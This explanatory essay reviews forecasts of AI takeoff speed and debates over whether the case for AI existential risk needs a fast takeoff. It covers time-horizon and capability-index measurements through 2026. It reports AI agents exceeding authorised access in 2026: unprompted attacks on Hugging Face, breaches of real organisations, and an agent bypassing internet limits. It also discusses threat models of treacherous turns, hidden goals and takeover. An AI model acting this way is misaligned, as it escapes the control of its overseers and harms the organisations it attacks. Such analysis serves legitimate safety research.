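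The calculation multiplies three numbers, each measuring how strongly one of these things responds to another. The first is the return to research effort, their equivalent of *r*, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much algorithmic efficiency raises an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A 1 percent increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. Each point has to add at least 15 percent for the product to exceed 1.

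Their rough estimate is that each point raises engineers' productivity by 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported being four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

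Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback probably wasn't self-sustaining yet. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely an overestimate, and engineering is only part of research, so the true gain per point may be lower than 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average, and they thought the gain per point was rising. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

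Even if AI progress accelerated in a self-sustaining way, it might be fast only on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and slow in messier fields. Economic growth might then change little. Takeover could still be a concern, because hacking depends heavily on programming, and Carlsmith's argument requires only that an AI be very good at something that brings power.

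### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the feedback loop as a reason to slow AI development. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He said that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*), but added that it was not yet fully autonomous, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

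His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet using a network of hijacked computers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to advance alignment. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments seek a global agreement, possibly with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

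Amodei made the speed limit more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic would also delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

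The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed, optimistically, that a full explosion would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add only 12 weeks, far short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is much closer to Amodei's target. The real delay would be shorter if older models continued the research during the waits.

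If Ord is right, a compulsory wait of any fixed length would also rule out the most extreme kind of explosion, because the time per cycle could never approach zero. The length would still matter a lot for less extreme but very fast growth, since a 14-day minimum allows 26 cycles a year and a 90-day minimum allows four.

### What these authors claim about takeoff

The forecasts all treat an intelligence explosion as at least possible, and none depends on recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. They mostly describe changes over months or a few years, which is fast by ordinary standards but moderate on Bostrom's scale. They differ more on concentration and what the danger is.

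| Work | Possible speed | Concentration | Dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Ten years of software progress in one | Several laboratories might do it | Misuse, disruption, concentrated power, loss of control |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman programming to superintelligence within a year | One company leads, with a rival close behind | Mainly misalignment |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Decades of progress in years or months | A possible result | Many, including AI takeover |
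| Cunningham and colleagues | Several generations of progress in a short period | A possible result | Misalignment, power imbalances, slow institutions |
| Chan and colleagues | Years of progress in months or less | A possible result | Too little time to adapt, loss of control, weaker checks on power |
| Amodei | Faster than safety work can follow | Not assumed | Misalignment, misuse, economic disruption |

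Chan and colleagues come closest to asserting a discontinuity. They say an explosion would be "a qualitative shift" from the largely steady progress of recent years, and anyone who extrapolated that pace would be surprised. But their model produces a smooth curve, and someone who knew *r* and expected AIs to take over the research could predict the acceleration in advance.

An explosion could also create concentration where there was little before. Suppose two laboratories follow the path that Chan and colleagues calculated, one three months behind the other. When the leader's pace has risen tenfold, its three-month lead is worth about 18 months of progress at the original pace. The rival could still catch up if it copied the leader's methods or if the leader hit a bottleneck first. This example supports a weaker claim than Bostrom's, because that lead may not be enough to dominate the world.

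These authors argue that the explosion would make misalignment harder to catch, but none of them relies on it to explain why AIs would be misaligned. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems as they do less of the research. Misaligned AIs could also "poison" the development of their successors, as the model in *AI 2027* plans to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says only that full recursive self-improvement "might increase" the risk of losing control.

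The feedback loop would be dangerous even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Automating the work of the state could also let a leader seize power with fewer people's help. MacAskill and Moorhouse add the dangers of new weapons of mass destruction and the question of how to treat digital minds. One reader of their paper objected that a takeover by misaligned AI would make all the other problems irrelevant, but someone who put the chance of takeover at 60 percent would still have to plan for the 40 percent chance that it doesn't happen.

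## Whether the case for risk needs a fast takeoff

The forecasts of automated AI research bear on how likely a fast takeoff is. They don't settle whether the case for existential risk needs one. In an argument for catastrophe, a fast takeoff can do up to four jobs:

- It can give one AI a decisive lead over everyone else, including other AIs.
- It can leave people no time to correct their errors.
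- It can make the dangerous system very different from the ones that developers tested.
- It can supply superhuman capability, for example through an AI that improves itself.

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, called the assumption of a discontinuous jump crucial to three of Bostrom's claims in *Superintelligence*: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people couldn't solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn was likely. "Discontinuous" is slightly too strong, because a smooth but very steep curve would support Bostrom's argument just as well.

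Even without a fast takeoff, competition can keep people from correcting misaligned AIs. Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) sorts people's reasons for working on AI safety into six arguments, including one based on speed and one based on competition. In the first, which Ngo attributes to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, people get no chance to correct a misaligned AI because its intelligence increases very quickly and it then prevents anyone from changing it. In the second, which he takes from Christiano, companies and countries that slow down to align their AIs lose to those that don't.

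The table shows what does each job in the six main works.

| Work | Decisive lead | No time to correct errors | Unlike the tested systems | Superhuman capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A takeoff that is short compared with the leader's head start | The same short takeoff, after secret preparation | The treacherous turn | Self-improvement or an overhang |
| Christiano | Not needed, because many systems fail together | Competition and growing dependence on AI | Systems that behave well until a crisis | Huge numbers of AIs doing the world's work |
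| Ngo | Rapid progress by one AGI, or gradual gains by many | Rapid progress, or governments that fail to coordinate | AIs that realise treachery wouldn't work yet | Training, copying, and AGIs that design better ones |
| Carlsmith | Not needed if most of the best systems are misaligned | Competition and deception | Situations that no test covered | Training that makes AI better than people at something that brings power |
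| Yudkowsky | One AI that needs no human infrastructure, or several that cooperate | Fast gains, or rivals who catch up within about two years | The first critical try | Training, with self-improvement as one route |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One AI, or many that wait for the same day | A first failure that nobody survives | The difference between Before and After | Better methods and more chips |

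Speed appears in several rows, but all of them except Bostrom's also include an alternative to it. Whether the case for risk needs a fast takeoff therefore depends on how good those alternatives are.

### Many failures instead of one winner

An argument for AI existential risk has to explain why other AIs don't stop the misaligned one. One explanation is that the misaligned AI has a decisive lead. Christiano instead describes a crisis in which many AIs fail together, but this explanation works only if their failures are linked.

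Suppose ten AI systems run a country's essential services, and people can cope as long as no more than five fail. Each system has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that six or more fail is about 1 in 6,800. If all ten share a flaw and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. Even a 1 percent chance of a flaw that disables all ten is about 68 times the chance of six or more independent failures.

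Links of this kind are plausible for AI, because thousands of companies can run copies of one model and rival developers train their models in similar ways. But an economy that had adopted AI over thirty years would also contain older models, systems from many countries and a lot of ordinary software. Christiano's scenario leaves open the empirical question of how much the flaws in these systems would overlap.

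According to one reader's summary of Adamczewski's essay, a decisive advantage depends on the gap between the most intelligent agent and the next most intelligent, whereas an argument without a single winner depends on the gap between AIs and people. That second gap can grow over decades while the leading AIs stay level with one another. The argument without a single winner therefore requires less speed, but it makes a stronger assumption about alignment, because misalignment has to be common among the leading AIs.

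Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe two ways for AIs to gain power that don't require one AI to outclass all others. A very large population of AIs could cooperate to seize power, or people could hand it over, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Only the first requires the AIs to cooperate from the start, and a billion AIs with different goals might be no more united than people are.

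### Competition and deception instead of lack of time

To correct a misaligned AI, someone has to notice the fault, find a repair and get developers to adopt it. Suppose these steps take one year, three years and one year. People then have enough time in a ten-year takeoff but not in a two-year one. If the AI's deception hides the fault for six years instead of one, and competition makes adoption take four years instead of one, the total rises from five years to 13. People would then fail even in a ten-year takeoff, though they would still succeed in a twenty-year one.

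So time still helps despite deception and competition, but people need more of it. One reader of Adamczewski's essay had "pretty high confidence" that a takeoff of 200 years would be slow enough, and was less sure the faster the takeoff. He imagined decades of worsening accidents, each followed by bitter political disagreement. Some countries might ban the research while others accelerated it because they expected smarter systems to help with alignment.

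The reader who summarised the essay wasn't satisfied with the obvious objection that people would fix the fault early, while the AIs were weak. Even if everyone can see that an early system is misaligned, the fault may be hard to repair, and the system may be "aligned enough" to be useful in the meantime, which gives its owners a reason to keep running it. He did expect people to handle the problem if it arose, but mostly because he had a general faith in humanity. He knew of no specific account of why it wouldn't arise or how people would fix it.

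Another reader pointed out that arms races depend on people expecting sudden growth to reward whoever moves first, so the argument from competition still relies on a belief in fast takeoff. A government that thinks the winner will be decided within a month has a reason to skip safety tests, even if takeoff will take fifteen years. Competition is a stronger substitute for an actual fast takeoff in that the belief does damage even if it is false, but a weaker one in that beliefs and rules can change more easily than the returns to AI research can.

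### A threshold instead of a jump

According to Adamczewski, Bostrom's treacherous turn needs a discontinuity, because without one people would presumably see weaker AIs try to hide their goals and fail. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's behaviour can change sharply when it becomes able to win, even if its abilities have grown smoothly until then. So a treacherous turn doesn't require a discontinuity, but Adamczewski was right that gradual progress gives weak AIs more opportunities to give themselves away.

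How many would do so depends partly on how well they judge their own chances. Suppose an AI will rebel if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it judges accurately, it waits until its real chance passes 60 percent. If it overestimates by 20 points, it rebels when its real chance passes 40 percent, and it fails almost six times out of ten. In a slow takeoff, developers might work for years with AIs whose real chance is between 40 and 60 percent, and some overconfident ones would probably rebel and fail. In a very fast takeoff, AIs could pass through this range before any of them had acted.

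The most useful warnings can't come very early, however. Carlsmith noted that an AI must have some understanding of itself, of people, and of how tests differ from real use before it can behave well in tests while planning to seek power later. He didn't think false statements by GPT-3 counted as a warning of this kind. The period for such warnings may also be short if AIs soon learn to avoid being caught.

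### Ordinary training instead of self-improvement

Yudkowsky made part of this substitution himself. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had criticised the idea of a "seed AI" that redesigns itself until it far surpasses people. Yudkowsky had coined that term in 1998, but in his reply he said he would now talk more generally about "capability gain", or how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. He considered self-improvement only one contributor to this growth, and noted that programs had recently become much better at Go very quickly without containing anything he would even remotely call a seed AI.

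A reader of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* attributed the change to AI's successes at narrow tasks, which made it easier to believe that an AI could take over the world with only a few mental abilities. The reader reasoned that if an AI needs 500 separate abilities, its makers probably can't build them all, so an argument for catastrophe has to explain where the rest will come from, and self-improvement was that explanation. If five abilities are enough, people might build them directly, and the argument would not need self-improvement.

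Recent short statements of the case rely on ordinary AI development. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave what he called the very basic argument, in which developers simply keep growing AIs with strange drives until the AIs are very smart. MIRI's *The Problem* begins with the AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a person can do, and with recent machine learning progress that seems to bring this goal within reach.

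Bales and colleagues also separate the argument that AIs will tend to seek power from the argument that human-level AI will lead to rapid further progress. The second argument gives one reason to expect AIs capable enough to be dangerous, but AIs could become that capable without such rapid progress.

Of the four substitutes, this one requires the weakest assumption, which is that developers will continue to succeed at what they are openly trying to do. It also contributes the least to the argument, because ordinary training can produce a superhuman AI without giving that AI a lead, shortening the time for repairs or making it unlike its predecessors. An argument that uses this substitute therefore still needs the other three.

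The people who made the substitution still believed in rapid growth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that the old explosion argument gives a sufficient condition for very fast progress, which is an AI that is better than people at everything relevant. Most participants in the debate would still expect such an AI to improve itself very quickly if it were placed in a world without any others. The essay quotes Christiano as saying that people working on alignment roughly agree that progress will already have exploded by the time AI reaches human level. They disagree about how much the world will have changed before then.

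### Whether the argument changed

Adamczewski thought the case for risk had changed since *Superintelligence*, which combined the alignment problem, a discontinuity in AI progress and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. Later authors gave up at least one of these. Christiano and Katja Grace kept the alignment problem without the discontinuity, but seemed to leave open whether the resulting harm would be existential. Other people worried that AI would make great-power war more likely, that someone would misuse it, or that competition would wear away human values. These risks don't depend on a discontinuity, but Adamczewski thought they were rarely existential. He also found that the newer arguments were less detailed than the old ones, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given person.

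Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, had similar complaints, according to its *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He believed that people had examined the classic arguments far too little, given how much they had invested because of them. Apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, very little writing explained how an AI accident could be existential, and very few sceptical experts had engaged with it fully. Some newer arguments seemed plausible to him, but he called them fragile and hard to evaluate because nobody had yet set them out at length.

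His own objection to the newer arguments was that gradual progress should give people warning, an objection Carlsmith tried to answer. It directly challenges the second and third jobs in the table. Carlsmith's 2021 report also largely answers Garfinkel's complaint about length, since it sets out a complete argument that assumes no particular takeoff.

In the online question-and-answer thread *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier people had wondered whether to encourage anyone to start a doctorate in machine learning, because it might be too late by the time the person graduated. He was "pretty confident" that people had since become less inclined, on average, to expect discontinuous progress or the very early arrival of advanced AI. He warned that his memory might be exaggerated and his experience unrepresentative, so his account is weak evidence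 about how many people changed their minds, and it doesn't show whether they had good reasons.

Ngo, who described himself as a newcomer to the field, listed several changes in its thinking in a discussion of his 2019 essay. People were paying less attention to recursive self-improvement and more to what happens when developers use more hardware. He thought a larger share of safety researchers expected a slow takeoff. People were also more concerned about AIs that learn the wrong goals in training, and more critical of the idea that an advanced AI must single-mindedly maximise something.

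He offered three explanations, all of which could be partly true. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, disagreed with them and developed their own. The original proponents might have changed their minds. Or only the proponents' emphasis might have changed, because they were misunderstood at first or had overemphasised some of their beliefs.

A participant in the early discussions gave the last explanation some support. He or she said that people had wanted a singleton partly because they feared that competition among many powers would end badly, not only because they expected one AI to race ahead. Yudkowsky's 2008 reply to Hanson about a group of AIs that does without people is further evidence that the alternative was already available. One reader of Adamczewski's essay added that some early concerns, such as whether an AI's values would remain stable while it modified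 itself, had nothing to do with sudden growth.

In a footnote that cites Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo, Carlsmith called the basic thrust of the argument fairly constant. He meant the idea that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were faulty, might have incentives to disempower humans.

Carlsmith and Adamczewski are describing different levels of the argument. Carlsmith's basic version leaves out how an AI would disempower anyone, and most of the changes Adamczewski describes are in that part. Two people can share the same basic worry while one expects a single AI to win in a week and the other expects institutions to gradually lose control over forty years. But they should want different precautions, so Adamczewski was right to ask which of these arguments people held.

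His account leaves out a common position. Another reader observed that many people who worried about a discontinuity thought it unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. If a discontinuity has a 10 percent chance of happening and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, it adds 5 percentage points of risk. Someone who holds this view can come to think a discontinuity much less likely and still accept the argument.

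### Refinement or retreat

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reconstructs, before criticising it, a version of the case that allows for either a fast or a slow takeoff. First, any given superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed. Second, the outcomes such AIs aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, such AIs would be able to take control of the future. They might do so rapidly, through an intelligence explosion or because even a mildly superhuman mind can find highly destructive ideas, or gradually, because greater intelligence lets them gather more power and resources than people can.

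The third step needs only one of these routes, so it is more probable than either alone. Suppose a rapid loss of control has a 20 percent chance, and a gradual one has a 25 percent chance if the rapid one doesn't happen. The chance of losing control is then 40 percent. If new evidence ruled out the rapid route, the chance would fall to 25 percent rather than to zero. The case became more general in that people with very different forecasts can accept it.

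*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, by Ngo, says it is a warning sign of motivated reasoning when a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons for them change, especially when the conclusions matter socially. Ngo also gave a counterexample, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, a person could have feared that someone would use them deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that a chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that they would destabilise politics. These fears were separate, so someone who gave up the fear of an oversized chain reaction would have had no reason to give up the other three.

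The participant from the early days replied to Ngo that some arguments will change in any field, however important, so changes should count against a field only if there are more of them than one would expect from an important field. Ngo answered that the expected number has no special significance, and he was right. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the changes would be if the concern were mistaken than if it were sound. Suppose the chance of such changes is 60 percent if the concern is sound and 80 percent if it is mistaken. Someone who began 50 percent confident that the concern was sound should then drop to about 43 percent, even though the changes were likely in both cases. This is a small adjustment, consistent with Ngo's description of the evidence as weak.

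He later added a note saying that his views had shifted significantly. He now thought that the arguments about maximising AIs, wrongly learned goals and economic competition, along with the observation that AGI would make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, were facets of one core argument. He no longer regarded the variety he had noticed in 2019 as a set of independent arguments. This makes the changes look more like refinement, and it means that the arguments should not be counted as separate pieces of support.

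Whether the general version is harder to refute depends on what its proponents would accept as evidence against it. Bostrom's second step would clearly be wrong if AIs went from human level to far beyond it while several projects stayed close together throughout. The later versions are compatible with that outcome, so there is one fewer way to test them.

Grace describes how the world might look if each of her objections to the case for AI risk were correct. AIs might make strategic plans to raise Walmart's profits without showing any desire to control everything else. Companies might easily build AI without goals of its own, and training might never unexpectedly produce an agent. People might train AIs to care about what particular humans care about, and then struggle to tell the AI's intentions from the human's. She compares this with programs that generate pictures of faces, which hardly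 ever leave out the nose. People could look for these signs at any takeoff speed.

An AI pretending to have good goals would show some of the same signs as an AI that has them. Grace acknowledges this problem. She thinks the gap between an AI's values and the intended ones may be very small if developers avoid creating an AI that pretends, but could be almost any size if they don't. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence against the general version of the argument than several projects staying level with each other would be against Bostrom's version.

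Different observations would count against the other versions. If repairs kept working as AIs became more capable, that would undermine Carlsmith's third premise. Christiano's scenarios would look less likely if people repeatedly took work back from AI after it had begun to go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's version is the hardest to test before a catastrophe, because they expect success with weaker AIs to be little evidence about stronger ones. A reliable way to read an AI's goals might still count against their version, if there were good reason to think it worked as well on stronger AIs.

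Their version would be no easier to test if they assumed a fast takeoff, because the evidence would still come from before the threshold and the danger after it. So their case is hard to refute more because of the threshold than because it drops the speed premise. The move away from fast takeoff looks more like a refinement than a retreat, since nobody had refuted fast takeoff when people began to rely on it less, and some of the premises that replaced it date back at least to 2008. The main drawback is that much of the argument now depends on AIs' goals, which are harder to observe than how quickly AIs improve.

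### The warnings of 2026

Garfinkel objects that if progress is gradual, people will notice misaligned behaviour before it is catastrophic and will then stop building systems that keep failing in the same way. The events of 2026 partly test both predictions.

The attack on Hugging Face that Amodei cited happened in July during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Neither company's agents had authorisation to act on these systems.

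OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).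 Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule followed in November.

Governments did less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It can't be a response to the attack on Hugging Face, because the state had finalised it by April 2026, before the attack.

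On the hopeful reading, Garfinkel was largely right. AIs misbehaved openly while people could still contain them, which counts against the suggestion that weak AIs may never do anything clearly alarming. The companies made the incidents public and gave up valuable training time, and OpenAI held back a product it had planned to sell. Carlsmith expected correction to begin this way. He thought frightening failures could lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws or make agreements, and that a bad enough failure might prompt a worldwide response that would seem impossible beforehand.

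OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the next agent got past its restrictions 23 days later. This second failure was less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but on the pessimistic reading it suggests that the repairs made in between had not solved the general problem of keeping agents within their limits. The companies decided how long to pause, and the accord lets them keep doing so. A company that pauses for longer than its rivals still risks losing its position.

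The incidents are also imperfect examples of this danger. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. They gained access that nobody had meant them to have, which fits Carlsmith's definition of seeking power, but this was far from trying to disempower anyone. Anthropic's cases involved mistakes in setting up the tests as well as the behaviour of its models. Such failures may be easier for people to notice and repair than those of an AI that is deliberately hiding its goals.

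Events in 2026 supported Garfinkel's first prediction. The second remains open, because a pause only begins a correction. Carlsmith argued that an adequate response would probably have to change at least one of the underlying conditions: how hard it is to align capable AIs, how strong the incentives are to deploy them anyway, or how many developers are able to take the risk. The pauses gave researchers a few weeks to work on alignment, and the accord might weaken the incentive to cut corners if the auditors have real influence, but neither measure reduces the number of developers. A few months of such measures would be a reasonable start if dangerous AI were twenty years away, but a poor start if it were only two years away.

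## What AI progress through 2026 shows about takeoff

Whether companies and governments are reacting quickly enough depends partly on how fast AI is improving. In 2014, Bostrom had no units for measuring machine intelligence. Researchers have since developed several, and by December 2026 they had measurements relevant to most of the five takeoff claims, though they knew much more about the speed of AI progress than about self-improvement.

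### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

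p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance at a half-hour task, 50 percent at a two-hour task and 20 percent at an eight-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone, and AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

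The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) also estimates a doubling time of about four months, using the horizon for 80 percent success. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

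These rates lead to very different forecasts. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and assumes that each rate continues.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach a working month (167 hours) | Time to reach a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 24 months | 49 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 14 months | 28 months |
| 89 days | 17 times | 10 months | 20 months |

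METR also found that an exponential curve fitted this growth much better than a hyperbola for models released from 2019 to March 2025. A hyperbola goes to infinity in finite time, as in one version of Bostrom's growth equation. The data showed no sign of such growth, but they came from before AI companies relied heavily on AI for their own research.

The measurements have since reached the limits of the test. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest tasks in the original collection take people about 16 hours, so any higher value comes from extending the curve beyond the data. If β is 1, a model that completes eight out of ten 16-hour tasks has an estimated horizon of 64 hours, and completing one more raises the estimate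 to 144 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Smaller errors in estimates of a model's time horizon matter less. METR's notes put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 137 minutes, while the January estimate was 214 minutes, before a correction that cut recent values by up to 20 percent. If the horizon doubles every four months, even the uncorrected difference amounts to less than three months of progress.

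A bigger problem is that the tasks are tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human testers lack an employee's background knowledge, so they probably take longer than an employee would. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. AI also does substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

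Tests based on paid work give lower estimates of AI ability but also show rapid growth. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the AI's results with professional work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best AI's share of acceptable results rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in eight months. The evaluators also tried using AI judges, which overestimated one model's success rate almost threefold.

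### Steady progress and sudden jumps

To find a discontinuity, researchers need a measure that stays useful for years. Most tests don't, because AI soon gets nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, gets around this by linking many tests together. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it borrows a technique from education that compares students who sat different exams. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a test is

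1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all three from the results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The method uses no information about dates or computing power, as Ho and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), so a steady trend in the index isn't something they built in. But a point has no natural size. A steady rise in points could still be an accelerating rise in what AI can accomplish.

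Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In another analysis, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. METR's time horizons also began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024.

The sharpest rise came in the second half of 2024. The best model's Epoch AI score rose from 130 in June to 142.7 in December, a gain that would have taken 19 months at the earlier rate. OpenAI's o1-mini alone added 6.6 points, or about ten months of progress. That was a break in the trend, but a tiny one compared with what AI Impacts looked for, which was inventions that brought decades of progress at once.

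The trend may have broken again in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and higher than the trend predicted. They call it "just one data point". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then reached the same level, which makes a fluke in one model less likely.

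A flaw in the scoring could still affect both. Epoch had changed its statistical method that month, and Tim H (2026) pointed out a problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A score of 100 percent would require infinite capability in the formula above, so Epoch has to treat it as slightly less. If α is 1, treating it as 99 percent puts the model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and treating it as 99.9 percent puts it 6.9 units above. The choice matters more as models get more perfect scores.

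Scores on single tests have jumped much more sharply. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5 percent in March 2026, 30 percent on 24 July and 62.7 percent on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9 percent for the September model, but that result used special software to manage the model's memory, so 62.7 percent is the fairer figure to compare with the earlier scores.

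The formula explains most of this apparent jump. Dividing the points a model won by the points it missed gives about 0.005 in March, 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. The last two scores are about six weeks apart, so the ratio grew roughly threefold a month in both periods, as the formula predicts if capability rises steadily. The growth was extremely fast but fairly smooth. Nobody could have known this in March, because a single score near zero doesn't show how fast scores are growing.

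AI progress can look like a sudden leap or as if it has barely started, depending on how hard the test is. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its easiest setting. At the hardest setting, most still won almost no runs, and the best won 20 percent.

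### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky expected AI to go quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. Bostrom suggested this might happen within a month or so.

AI has improved almost that fast on some tests. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Six months earlier, the best models could hardly score on the test.

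But AI abilities don't lie on a single line from idiot to genius. Most people score nearly perfectly on tests of abstract reasoning and little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A model can also be stronger in one technical field than in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where an Anthropic model scored 167.

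Epoch also tested AI on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt per task. The two best met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did well at programming and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

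These results count against the idea that one general ability will take AI through the whole human range within weeks. In March 2023, GPT-4 could already discuss almost any subject better than a village idiot, yet more than three years later its successors were still worse than ordinary researchers at deciding which experiment to run. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about individual abilities, since AI usually keeps improving after it reaches human level.

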